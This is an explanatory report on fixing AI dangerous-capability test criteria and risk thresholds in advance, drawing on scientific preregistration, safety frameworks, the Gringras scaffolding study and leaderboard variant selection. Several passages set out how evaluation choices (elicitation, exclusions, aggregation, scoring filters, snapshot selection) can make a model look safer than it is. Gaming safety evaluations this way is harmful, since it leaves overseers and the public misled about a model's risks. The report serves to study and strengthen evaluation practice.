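# Fixing evaluation criteria and risk thresholds before frontier AI test results are known

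## What is fixed in advance, and why it matters

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, test them for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. The company then decides whether to release the model, strengthen its safeguards first or hold it back. Fixing the criteria in advance means writing down, before anyone has seen a score, which tests will count, which results will clear the model and what the company will do otherwise. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study by filing a dated plan with a third party before they see the data. Both practices are meant to keep people from choosing a standard after they know which one would suit them.

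Since 2023, most leading frontier developers have published descriptions of the abilities they would consider dangerous and promised some response to them. But few have published the exact tests and scores that would determine whether a model has those abilities.

### Evaluations, safety frameworks and safety cases

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes three common designs. In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, they infer that it adds no biological risk. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe stands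 between an attacker and success, such as practical laboratory work. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless version of a whole attack sequence, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Trials with human participants take much longer than automated benchmarks, which often give only a partial picture, but they provide better evidence about the real world.

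A poor score is informative only if the testers tried hard to get a good one. This effort, called elicitation, uses better prompts, extra tools or further training to draw out the model's full ability.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities it tests its models for, which levels it counts as dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic (2026) describes the underlying idea as a set of if-then commitments, in which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. That level is called a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree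 make and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. It found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and only seven had a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Most described their thresholds in words, but xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks.

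A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm that the developer, or society, will accept. For example, a developer could set a risk threshold by promising that the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing more than a stated sum will stay below one per cent. It would still need a way to work out which capabilities push the chance above that limit.

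A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It supports a main claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). In that example, the main claim rests on two narrower ones, that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Evaluation results and other evidence support the claims at the lowest level. Barrett and colleagues write that a developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm (an inability argument), that it has the ability but controls prevent the harm, or that it has the ability but can be trusted not to use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) advises developers to sketch the case while still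 planning a training run, and to commit to not deploying the model until the case has passed internal review.

### Threshold, test, pass rule and consequence

A developer can fix four things before testing. The threshold is the level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. The test is the procedure for measuring the model's ability, including the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the effort spent on elicitation. The pass rule, which engineers call an acceptance criterion, defines which results clear the model. The consequence is what the developer will do if the model does not pass. An evaluation plan is a document that sets the tests, the analysis and the pass rule before testing starts.

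Suppose a company, Larch, announces that if a model gives a novice serious help in growing a dangerous pathogen, it will not release the model until it has built filters to block that help. Larch has now fixed a threshold and a consequence. Its scientists then give forty novices a harmless laboratory task and let twenty of them use the model. Nine of those twenty succeed, compared with four of the twenty without it. One manager points out that the success rate has more than doubled. Another replies that chance alone would produce a gap this wide in about one trial in six, and proposes to launch. Both have read the data correctly, but the announcement does not settle their dispute because Larch never defined "serious help". Larch could have prevented the dispute by adding one sentence before the trial: "We will treat a gap of twenty percentage points or more as serious help." The observed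 gap was twenty-five points, so Larch would then have had to build the filters before release.

Larch could also have done the reverse by specifying the trial and the twenty-point rule in detail but promising only to "consider further measures" if the model failed. The test would then give a clear pass or fail, but Larch could still decide afterwards how a failure affected the launch.

Real frameworks have similar gaps. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold but the company had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. The first condition specifies what happens when a model passes but not exactly what counts as passing, since someone has to decide what distance is sufficient. *Towards Frontier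 Safety Policies Plus* (2025) criticizes developers' capability thresholds more broadly as "divergent and under-specified" and proposes replacing them with standard measures of simpler precursor skills.

OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra in August 2026 is an example of criteria being only partly fixed in advance. Its framework had already defined a "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which a model could reach, for example, by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had left out the details of the evaluations and had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level. When Astra's early results came in, OpenAI combined them with expert assessments and concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. *Responding to the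 next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. An open pass rule therefore does not have to produce a lenient verdict, but outsiders cannot check whether the same scores would have led to the same verdict under a tighter launch schedule.

Safety cases also need a pass rule that sets how much confidence is enough, because the evidence almost never proves the top claim. Aircraft software makers have a standard that matches the rigour of assurance work to the level of risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself. In a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, they found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in every component. They caution that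 this figure assumes the claims are independent and must all hold, and that a case with separate lines of support for the same claim might need less confidence in each component.

### Motivated reasoning

People who write a safety case for their own product generally want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues connect this to motivated reasoning, psychologists' term for how motives influence thinking. Such reasoning can be accuracy-oriented, where a person wants the correct answer, or goal-oriented, where the person wants a particular answer. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers will slip into goal-oriented reasoning and try to show that their product is safe instead of finding out whether it is.

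This can happen even when testers are honest. They usually cannot have a model carry out a real attack, so they choose a proxy task that resembles one. If they already believe the model is harmless, confirmation bias (the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief) may lead them to choose a proxy that is unusually hard or otherwise unlikely to bring out the dangerous ability. When the model fails, it appears to lack that ability. Overconfidence can have a similar effect when a team trusts a method that has underestimated models elsewhere. In a close-knit team, groupthink can keep members from challenging such choices.

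The pressure is greatest just before a launch, when the developer has already paid for training and an unwelcome result means more spending and lost time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described even a six-week delay as "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A team that has to choose between two defensible readings of a borderline result knows which one would lead to more spending and delay.

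Barrett and colleagues base this argument on general psychology, not on observations of a developer judging its own model. They also had fifty copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play the part of experts, and this simulated panel estimated a 66 per cent probability that evaluators bias their tasks under pressure. The estimate adds little because it does not measure how evaluators behave. The incentives and the psychological findings about people in general are a reasonable basis for precautions, but they do not show how often evaluators reach the wrong verdict.

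Barrett and colleagues propose organised opposition as a remedy. Developers make the strongest case for safety they can, while challengers inside and outside the company look for flaws. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Fixing the criteria beforehand addresses the same bias earlier, by settling some choices before anyone knows which result they will favour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers register the categories of harm, the failure rates they aim to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before any deployment decision, because this prevents reframing after the fact. That claim is too strong, since a developer can still depart from its plan, though a public record makes the departure visible. A developer can also write an undemanding plan,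 especially if it knows how its previous model scored, and only a critical reader of the plan would catch that.

The opposite worry is that a plan fixed too early commits people to the wrong test. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping prespecified evaluations in October 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or prove too conservative, and that the company's most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them beforehand. A plan written for the chatbots of 2023 would have been little use for testing today's models, which browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

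### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish similar policies. Anthropic adopted version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October.

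Google DeepMind (2025) issued the second version of its framework on 4 February. OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April. In May, Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which mainly address chemical and biological weapons, for the first models it judged to need them. Google DeepMind (2025) issued the third version of its framework on 22 September.

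Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and began publishing Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the danger from its models. Google DeepMind added a class of "tracked" capability levels on 17 April. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to address legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

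OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, linked that finding and a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face to the company's work on stronger safeguards throughout training.

In an outside assessment on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns models that replace or greatly speed up its own researchers (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). At the end of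 the month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. ABC News reported on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

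## How the same test results can support different verdicts

The two managers at Larch disagreed over what a gap of twenty-five points meant. Before measuring that gap, Larch's scientists had decided which novices to recruit, how long to give them and what counted as finishing the task. They could have defended several answers to each question, and some would have produced a different gap. Years before anyone tested AI models for dangerous abilities, psychologists had measured how much such choices can change a result.

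### Researcher degrees of freedom

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a scientist makes while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop recruiting, which observations to exclude and which groups to compare. Scientists rarely settle all of these beforehand. They commonly try a few alternatives and report the one that "worked".

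For each scenario, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 random samples with no real effect. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a single planned test should give a false positive in about one sample in twenty. The table shows how often at least one analysis gave a false positive when the researcher had some freedom to choose among analyses.

| What the researcher may choose | False effects found |
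|---|---|
| Nothing (one planned test) | 5% |
| Which of two outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four of these | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues also used a real experiment to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song can make people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and then gave their dates of birth. Using a standard statistical method to adjust for the age of each student's father, the researchers found that the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference.

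Researchers can reach different verdicts from the same results without being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues checked how implausibly fast reaction times were handled in about thirty published articles. They found cut-offs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds, as well as several based on percentages or averages. Each of these rules is defensible, so a researcher who hopes for a particular result will tend to find good reasons for the rule that produces it.

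Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem affects even researchers who run only one test. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about exclusions, categories and comparisons. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ before seeing y. A researcher who is fishing for a result computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most scientists instead compute T once but choose φ after looking at the data, which makes the test T(y; φ(y)).

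"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the example of a study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can reason that men are more ideological and test the men. If it appears only among women, the researcher can reason that women are more sensitive to context and test the women. Either way, the researcher runs one test and has a sensible reason for it. But the test's 5 per cent false-positive rate holds only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data had looked like. A safety team has the same problem if it reads its transcripts after a worrying score and makes one reasonable exclusion, but would have had no reason to read them after a reassuring score.

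Gelman and Loken add that these choices would matter much less if the real differences and the samples were large and the measurements were precise. If a model fails every hacking task, or solves every one, all sensible analyses will reach the same verdict, so these choices matter most for models near a threshold.

Experts working in good faith can reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same records of 2,053 footballers and 3,147 referees and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds),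 with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the spread, and results also differed among the analyses that other participants rated highly.

The disagreement had limits. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, as the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* points out. The exercise also used only one data set, which Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* after many readers had drawn sweeping conclusions about social science. But a split of twenty to nine is a serious problem for a yes-or-no decision, and it arose among analysts who had no product launch depending on the result.

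### The choices open to an evaluator

Experiments on AI models offer even more room for choice. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that the time and money needed to recruit human participants discourage researchers from trying every variation, whereas trying a new prompt or setting on a model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen just before, in 2,430 versions of the same experiment. Differences between versions included the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse.

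In a test for dangerous abilities, the same freedom can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose Larch announces that it will add safeguards if its next model solves at least twenty-five of fifty hacking tasks, and then runs the test.

**Elicitation effort.** The model solves eighteen tasks with a plain prompt and twenty-three after evaluators spend two weeks improving the prompts and tools. Barnett and Thiergart (*Declare and Justify*, 2024) ask how evaluators could show that they had tried hard enough. For misuse by people, they think evaluators may be able to show this, for instance by testing a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. For harm that a model might cause on its own, evaluators would need to get close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for evaluators to show that they have. Anthropic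 acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it believed the effect was small.

Larch then gives the model ten attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which raises the total to thirty-one. If attempts are independent, a task that the model solves on one attempt in ten has a 65 per cent chance of being solved at least once in ten attempts. It makes sense to count the best of ten if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but only one attempt if the first failure would raise the alarm.

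**"Spurious" successes.** Larch's engineers read the thirty-one successful transcripts and found that in seven, the model had copied the answer from a file left in the test environment by mistake. They excluded these, which lowered the count to twenty-four, few enough that the model no longer needed the safeguards. But real intruders also get in by finding forgotten files. The review was also one-sided, because reading only the successes could only lower the count. A tool may have crashed in some of the nineteen failures, and repeating those tests could have raised the count.

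A model looks less helpful when the human comparison group is stronger. In Larch's earlier pathogen trial, four of the twenty unaided novices succeeded. With unrestricted internet access and an extra week, seven might have done so. The gap would then have shrunk from twenty-five points to ten, below the twenty-point threshold in Larch's rule. Larch had not specified which kind of comparison group to use.

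The verdict can depend on how answers are scored. A program can check whether a hacking attempt worked, but someone has to judge a written answer about growing a pathogen. That answer will score higher if partial credit is allowed than if the instructions must be complete and correct. A crude filter that counts every reply containing "I can't" as a refusal will miss a reply that apologises and then explains the method, which makes the model look safer than it is.

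**Aggregation.** The twenty-four remaining successes might include nine of the ten tasks on breaking into company networks. The overall score is still below the threshold, but if Larch had applied its fifty per cent rule to each type of task separately, the model would have far exceeded it on network break-ins. Separate scores matter because an attacker needs only one kind of attack to work.

A model changes throughout its training, so a test on an early snapshot can miss abilities that appear later. In a test on the finished product, any refusals learned in safety training count as failures and hide what the model could do for someone who removed that training. Outsiders often cannot tell which version a score belongs to. Vaccaro notes that a provider may alter a model's behaviour without changing its name, and an audit cited in David Gringras's work on safety testing found that only 18.4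 per cent of 4,766 academic papers stated when the evaluation took place.

Larch's scores on the same fifty tasks thus range from eighteen to thirty-one, and there was a reasonable argument for each step.

### Question format and scoring rules

The Larch figures are invented, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured effects of this kind on real models. It tested whether a model's safety scores still hold when developers build it into a scaffold, a larger system that gives the model tools or divides its work into steps. The study covered six models as they stood in February 2026: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. The second had another copy of the model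 criticise its answer. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness about common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the hypotheses, statistical models and scoring rules with the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans, before collecting the data. Under the plan, results within two percentage points of each other would count as practically equivalent. After exclusions, the main study had 60,112 scored evaluations.

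Two of the scaffolds each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, which was within the registered margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Gringras found that when map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually removed the answer options, so the parts of the system working on the question were answering a different kind of question. The lower score might therefore be due to the test as much as to the model.

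That suspicion led to a smaller experiment in which five of the models answered 220 matched questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, giving 4,400 records. The open-ended version raised the safety score by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy, but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 9.2 points. The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form (57 per cent, against 42 for Opus 4.6) to Opus 4.6 in open-ended form (75 per cent, against 60 for GPT-5.2). Under a rule requiring a score of at least 50 per cent, Opus 4.6 would have failed in multiple-choice form and passed in open-ended form.

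These gaps reflect changes in both answer format and scoring method, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras fixed the design before collecting these data but did not register it, and labels the experiment exploratory. It shows how much the verdict can depend on the whole testing procedure, but not which format is more accurate.

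Gringras's plan lists 29 separate choices in the analysis, including which AI model acts as judge and where to cut off long responses. The paper reports results for only some of the possible combinations, in 18 main analyses that vary three choices and 384 wider ones that vary nine. Map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18 main analyses and in 249 of the 256 wider ones that included it, but smaller effects depended more on the choices. For example, with the tool-using scaffold, Gemini's score on multiple-choice questions fell by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe and rose by 0.6 if they were left out.

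The scoring rule made a larger difference. Gringras used an AI judge, as registered, to decide whether a model had refused a request, and compared it with a simpler program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The simpler program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. It showed DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests worsening by 14.2 points, while the judge showed it improving by 3.6. It also showed a 28.6-point collapse in agreement that did not appear with the judge. Only the finding on excessive refusals was similar under both methods, at 15.3 points with one and 13.7 with the other.

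An earlier version of Gringras's paper used the phrase-matching program, contrary to the registered plan. Gringras returned to the judge in the revised version and disclosed the change. Registration did not prevent the departure, but it let readers check the paper against the plan. Gringras also disclosed other changes, including a different main statistical model, the later addition of a sixth AI model, and new sycophancy questions to replace ones that turned out to test factual knowledge.

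How far these results apply to dangerous abilities is uncertain. Gringras tested what the paper calls proxy properties, such as bias and sycophancy, and did not test help with weapons, cyberattacks or deception. The scaffolds were simple and lacked the search tools and memory that commercial systems often have. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving that model out reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points and made the two small scaffold effects statistically insignificant.

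Gringras argues that if scores for such well-understood properties depend on format, nobody should assume that scores for catastrophic risks do not. This is a good reason to run the same comparison on dangerous-capability tests, but the effect there could be quite different in size. For example, there is less room to dispute the score when a program confirms a break-in during a hacking test than when a judge reads a paragraph. The paper's evidence against relying on averages is more direct. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse at resisting sycophancy and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better, while the average across models moved by only 0.4 points. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is too unreliable to base a release decision on.

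### Reporting only the best variant

A developer can also run every test correctly and then choose which model's result to publish. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

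The highest score is likely to be too high even when the variants are equally good, because each score contains some random error from the votes and the top one has probably benefited from luck. With 27 identical models, the top scorer would on average appear about two standard errors better than it was. If the standard error were ten rating points, its score would be inflated by about twenty points.

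Singh and colleagues had a conflict of interest. Several worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the investigation began when they noticed that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer contests than its rivals. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed parts of their account. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that identical copies of a model had received statistically compatible scores of 1069 and 1054, with overlapping margins of error. Those scores do suggest that the two copies were equally good, but they also show that a company could gain fifteen points by submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher score.

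The operators' better argument is that the bias from luck fades quickly as new users vote on the released model. Arena, as the organisation is now called, promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a variant that suits the tastes of the site's voters without being better in general, because new voters on the same site will share those tastes. The operators had also replied that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, who writes a blog on AI tools, objected that this missed the point, since companies could still use the scores to choose which model to release and keep the other results unpublished.

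Researchers can select models in the same way when they write up an experiment. In Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring test, a researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed the human-like bias and present them as evidence that the result was robust. A reader who saw only those three could not know about the rest.

Safety testing reverses the incentive, because developers benefit from the lowest score rather than the highest. A developer could test several late snapshots of a model, report the score of the one that did worst at hacking, and release a slightly different one. Singh and colleagues audited a leaderboard that ranks models by popularity, so their audit cannot show how often this happens with dangerous abilities. But their main recommendation, that the leaderboard should permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, would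 also apply to safety tests. The developer would have to name the snapshot in its evaluation plan and report the results of every other version it tried.

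## How preregistration works in science and what it changed

Medical researchers have had similar trouble with unreported results. A heart trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of an artery. If only one of these improves, the investigators are tempted to present it as the main outcome they had planned to study. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators declare a trial's main outcome in advance. In 2004, an international committee of medical editors began requiring registration for publication in its journals. Many psychologists and economists took up preregistration in the 2010s.

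### Writing a plan and departing from it

A full plan names the hypothesis, the sample, the rules for excluding data, the outcome measures, the statistical test and the result that would count for or against the hypothesis. A plan for Larch's pathogen trial might keep the twenty-point rule and add that a random draw decides which twenty of the forty novices may use the model. Everyone would get two weeks and unrestricted internet access. Two biologists who do not know who used the model would judge whether each culture grew, and anyone who dropped out would count as having failed. The strictest plans also include the analysis code, which researchers write and test on simulated data, because code leaves less room for interpretation than a written description.

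Researchers upload the plan to a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which timestamps it. They can usually keep it private until they publish. The timestamp proves when the plan was uploaded, but not that the researchers hadn't already seen the data. Some methodologists therefore reserve "preregistration" for studies whose researchers can show that they had no access to the data, either because the data did not exist yet or because an archive controlled who could see them.

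Researchers can still explore their data after preregistering a plan. If Larch's scientists notice that the model helped only the novices who spoke fluent English, they can report it, as long as they label it as unplanned. It then becomes a hypothesis for the next trial.

Researchers also depart from their plans, often for good reasons. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, lists unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing details, data that violate an assumption of the planned test, and supporting hypotheses that turn out to be false. Such a change can make the conclusion more valid but the test less severe, meaning less likely to contradict the claim if the claim is wrong. Suppose a planned analysis finds no significant effect, the researchers then notice a few absurd values they had not planned to exclude, and the effect becomes significant once they remove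 them. The second analysis may well be better, but it gave the researchers a second chance to find an effect, which makes a false positive more likely.

Researchers who deviate from their plan are therefore advised to report what they changed, when and why, and how the change affects the severity of the test. Giving the result under the original plan also helps. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Preregistration in practice*, a study of preregistration itself. They realised late that counting some of the planned hypotheses would make their comparison unfair, so they left those out and showed that including them barely altered the result. Researchers may fear that admitting a change will damage their credibility, but according to Willroth and Atherton (2024), journal editors consider some deviations harmless and object more to concealment.

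### Registered Reports

An ordinary preregistration restrains the researcher, but the journal can still reject the study for null results. A Registered Report also binds the journal. As Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe the format, authors first submit their question, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers request changes before the study begins. If the journal approves the plan, it grants "in principle acceptance", which commits it to publishing the paper whether or not the data support the hypothesis, provided the authors follow the protocol and interpret the results in line with the evidence. The authors then run the study, and a second round of review checks whether they kept to the plan and whether their conclusions follow from the results. The main drawback is delay, since authors can't start collecting data until the first review is over.

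The idea predates the current reform movement. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace it to the parapsychologist Martin Johnson, who introduced a prototype at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. They compared the journal's registered and unregistered papers over seventeen years and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the format reduced questionable practices.

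### Do registered studies report fewer successes?

If researchers had been choosing their outcomes and analyses after seeing the data, registration should lower the share of studies with positive results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this drop in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of a set of psychology Registered Reports with the first hypothesis in each of a random sample of ordinary psychology papers. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same year.

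| Comparison | Positive results without registration | Positive results with registration |
|---|---|---|
| Heart trials published before 2000 and from 2000 on (Kaplan and Irvin) | 57% (17 of 30) | 8% (2 of 25) |
| Standard psychology papers and Registered Reports (Scheel and colleagues) | 96% (of 152) | 44% (of 71) |
| Matched psychology studies (van den Akker and colleagues) | 68% | 69% |

All three comparisons are correlational. Nobody assigned researchers at random to register their work, so something else about the registered studies may explain the differences.

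None of the thirty earlier heart trials were registered before publication and all twenty-five later ones were, so the effect of registration is hard to separate from other changes over time. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some rival explanations. For example, the later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64 per cent of them tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60 per cent of the earlier ones. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become much more involved in designing trials. By the start dates in the paper, eighteen of the twenty-five later trials also received their first funding before 2000, so registration before publication did not always mean registration before data collection.

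Twelve of the paper's twenty-five registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, their success rate might have been close to that of the earlier trials. This shows how much opportunity there was to switch outcomes, but not that the earlier investigators did so.

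The gap in psychology also has more than one possible cause. Researchers may prefer Registered Reports for testing ideas they doubt, and a journal that has already accepted a study cannot reject it for finding no effect. Still, the figure for ordinary papers is hard to believe. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that such high success rates are at odds with the low statistical power of psychology studies, meaning their low chance of detecting a real effect.

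The matched comparison found no such gap. That would fit if much of the difference in Registered Reports came from the journal's commitment and little from the plan, but the comparison did not measure both groups in the same way. Van den Akker and colleagues counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly every statistical result in the others, including minor ones that researchers had little reason to manipulate. The preregistered studies were better prepared. Researchers calculated how large a sample they needed in 55 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent of the unregistered studies, and the median sample was 216 people instead of 116. Preregistration may not have caused these differences, since more careful researchers may simply be more likely to preregister.

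Ratings by other scientists also favor Registered Reports. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to compare 29 Registered Reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, the raters judged the Registered Reports much more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

### Vague plans and switched outcomes

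The detail of the plan seems to matter more than registration itself. Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, because the American Economic Association's registry makes an analysis plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this to separate the effects of registration and analysis plans in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in fifteen leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 reported preregistered trials, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

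One method Brodeur and colleagues used compares how many results fall just on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If researchers analyse honestly and journals publish impartially, the numbers should be about equal. A surplus on the significant side suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance or that non-significant results went unpublished. The study found no evidence that registration alone reduced this distortion, but there was less of it in studies with an analysis plan, at least around the 5 per cent level that economists care about most.

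This too is a correlation, and the researchers who volunteer a detailed plan may be the least inclined to distort their results. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not survive if journals made plans compulsory. They also counted a trial as preregistered if its entry predated the end of the trial, though a strict definition would require an earlier entry. They call their own study exploratory because they cannot prove that they posted their plan before running any analysis. They cite an unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys that found no change in results near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. That finding is a reason not to credit registration alone with the drop in the heart trials.

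A detailed plan still has little effect if nobody compares it with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made that comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began, listed the outcomes it specified and searched the paper for them. Their test was lenient, because they counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

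Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 to the five journals, all of which had endorsed the reporting standard that the papers broke. The journals published 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received.

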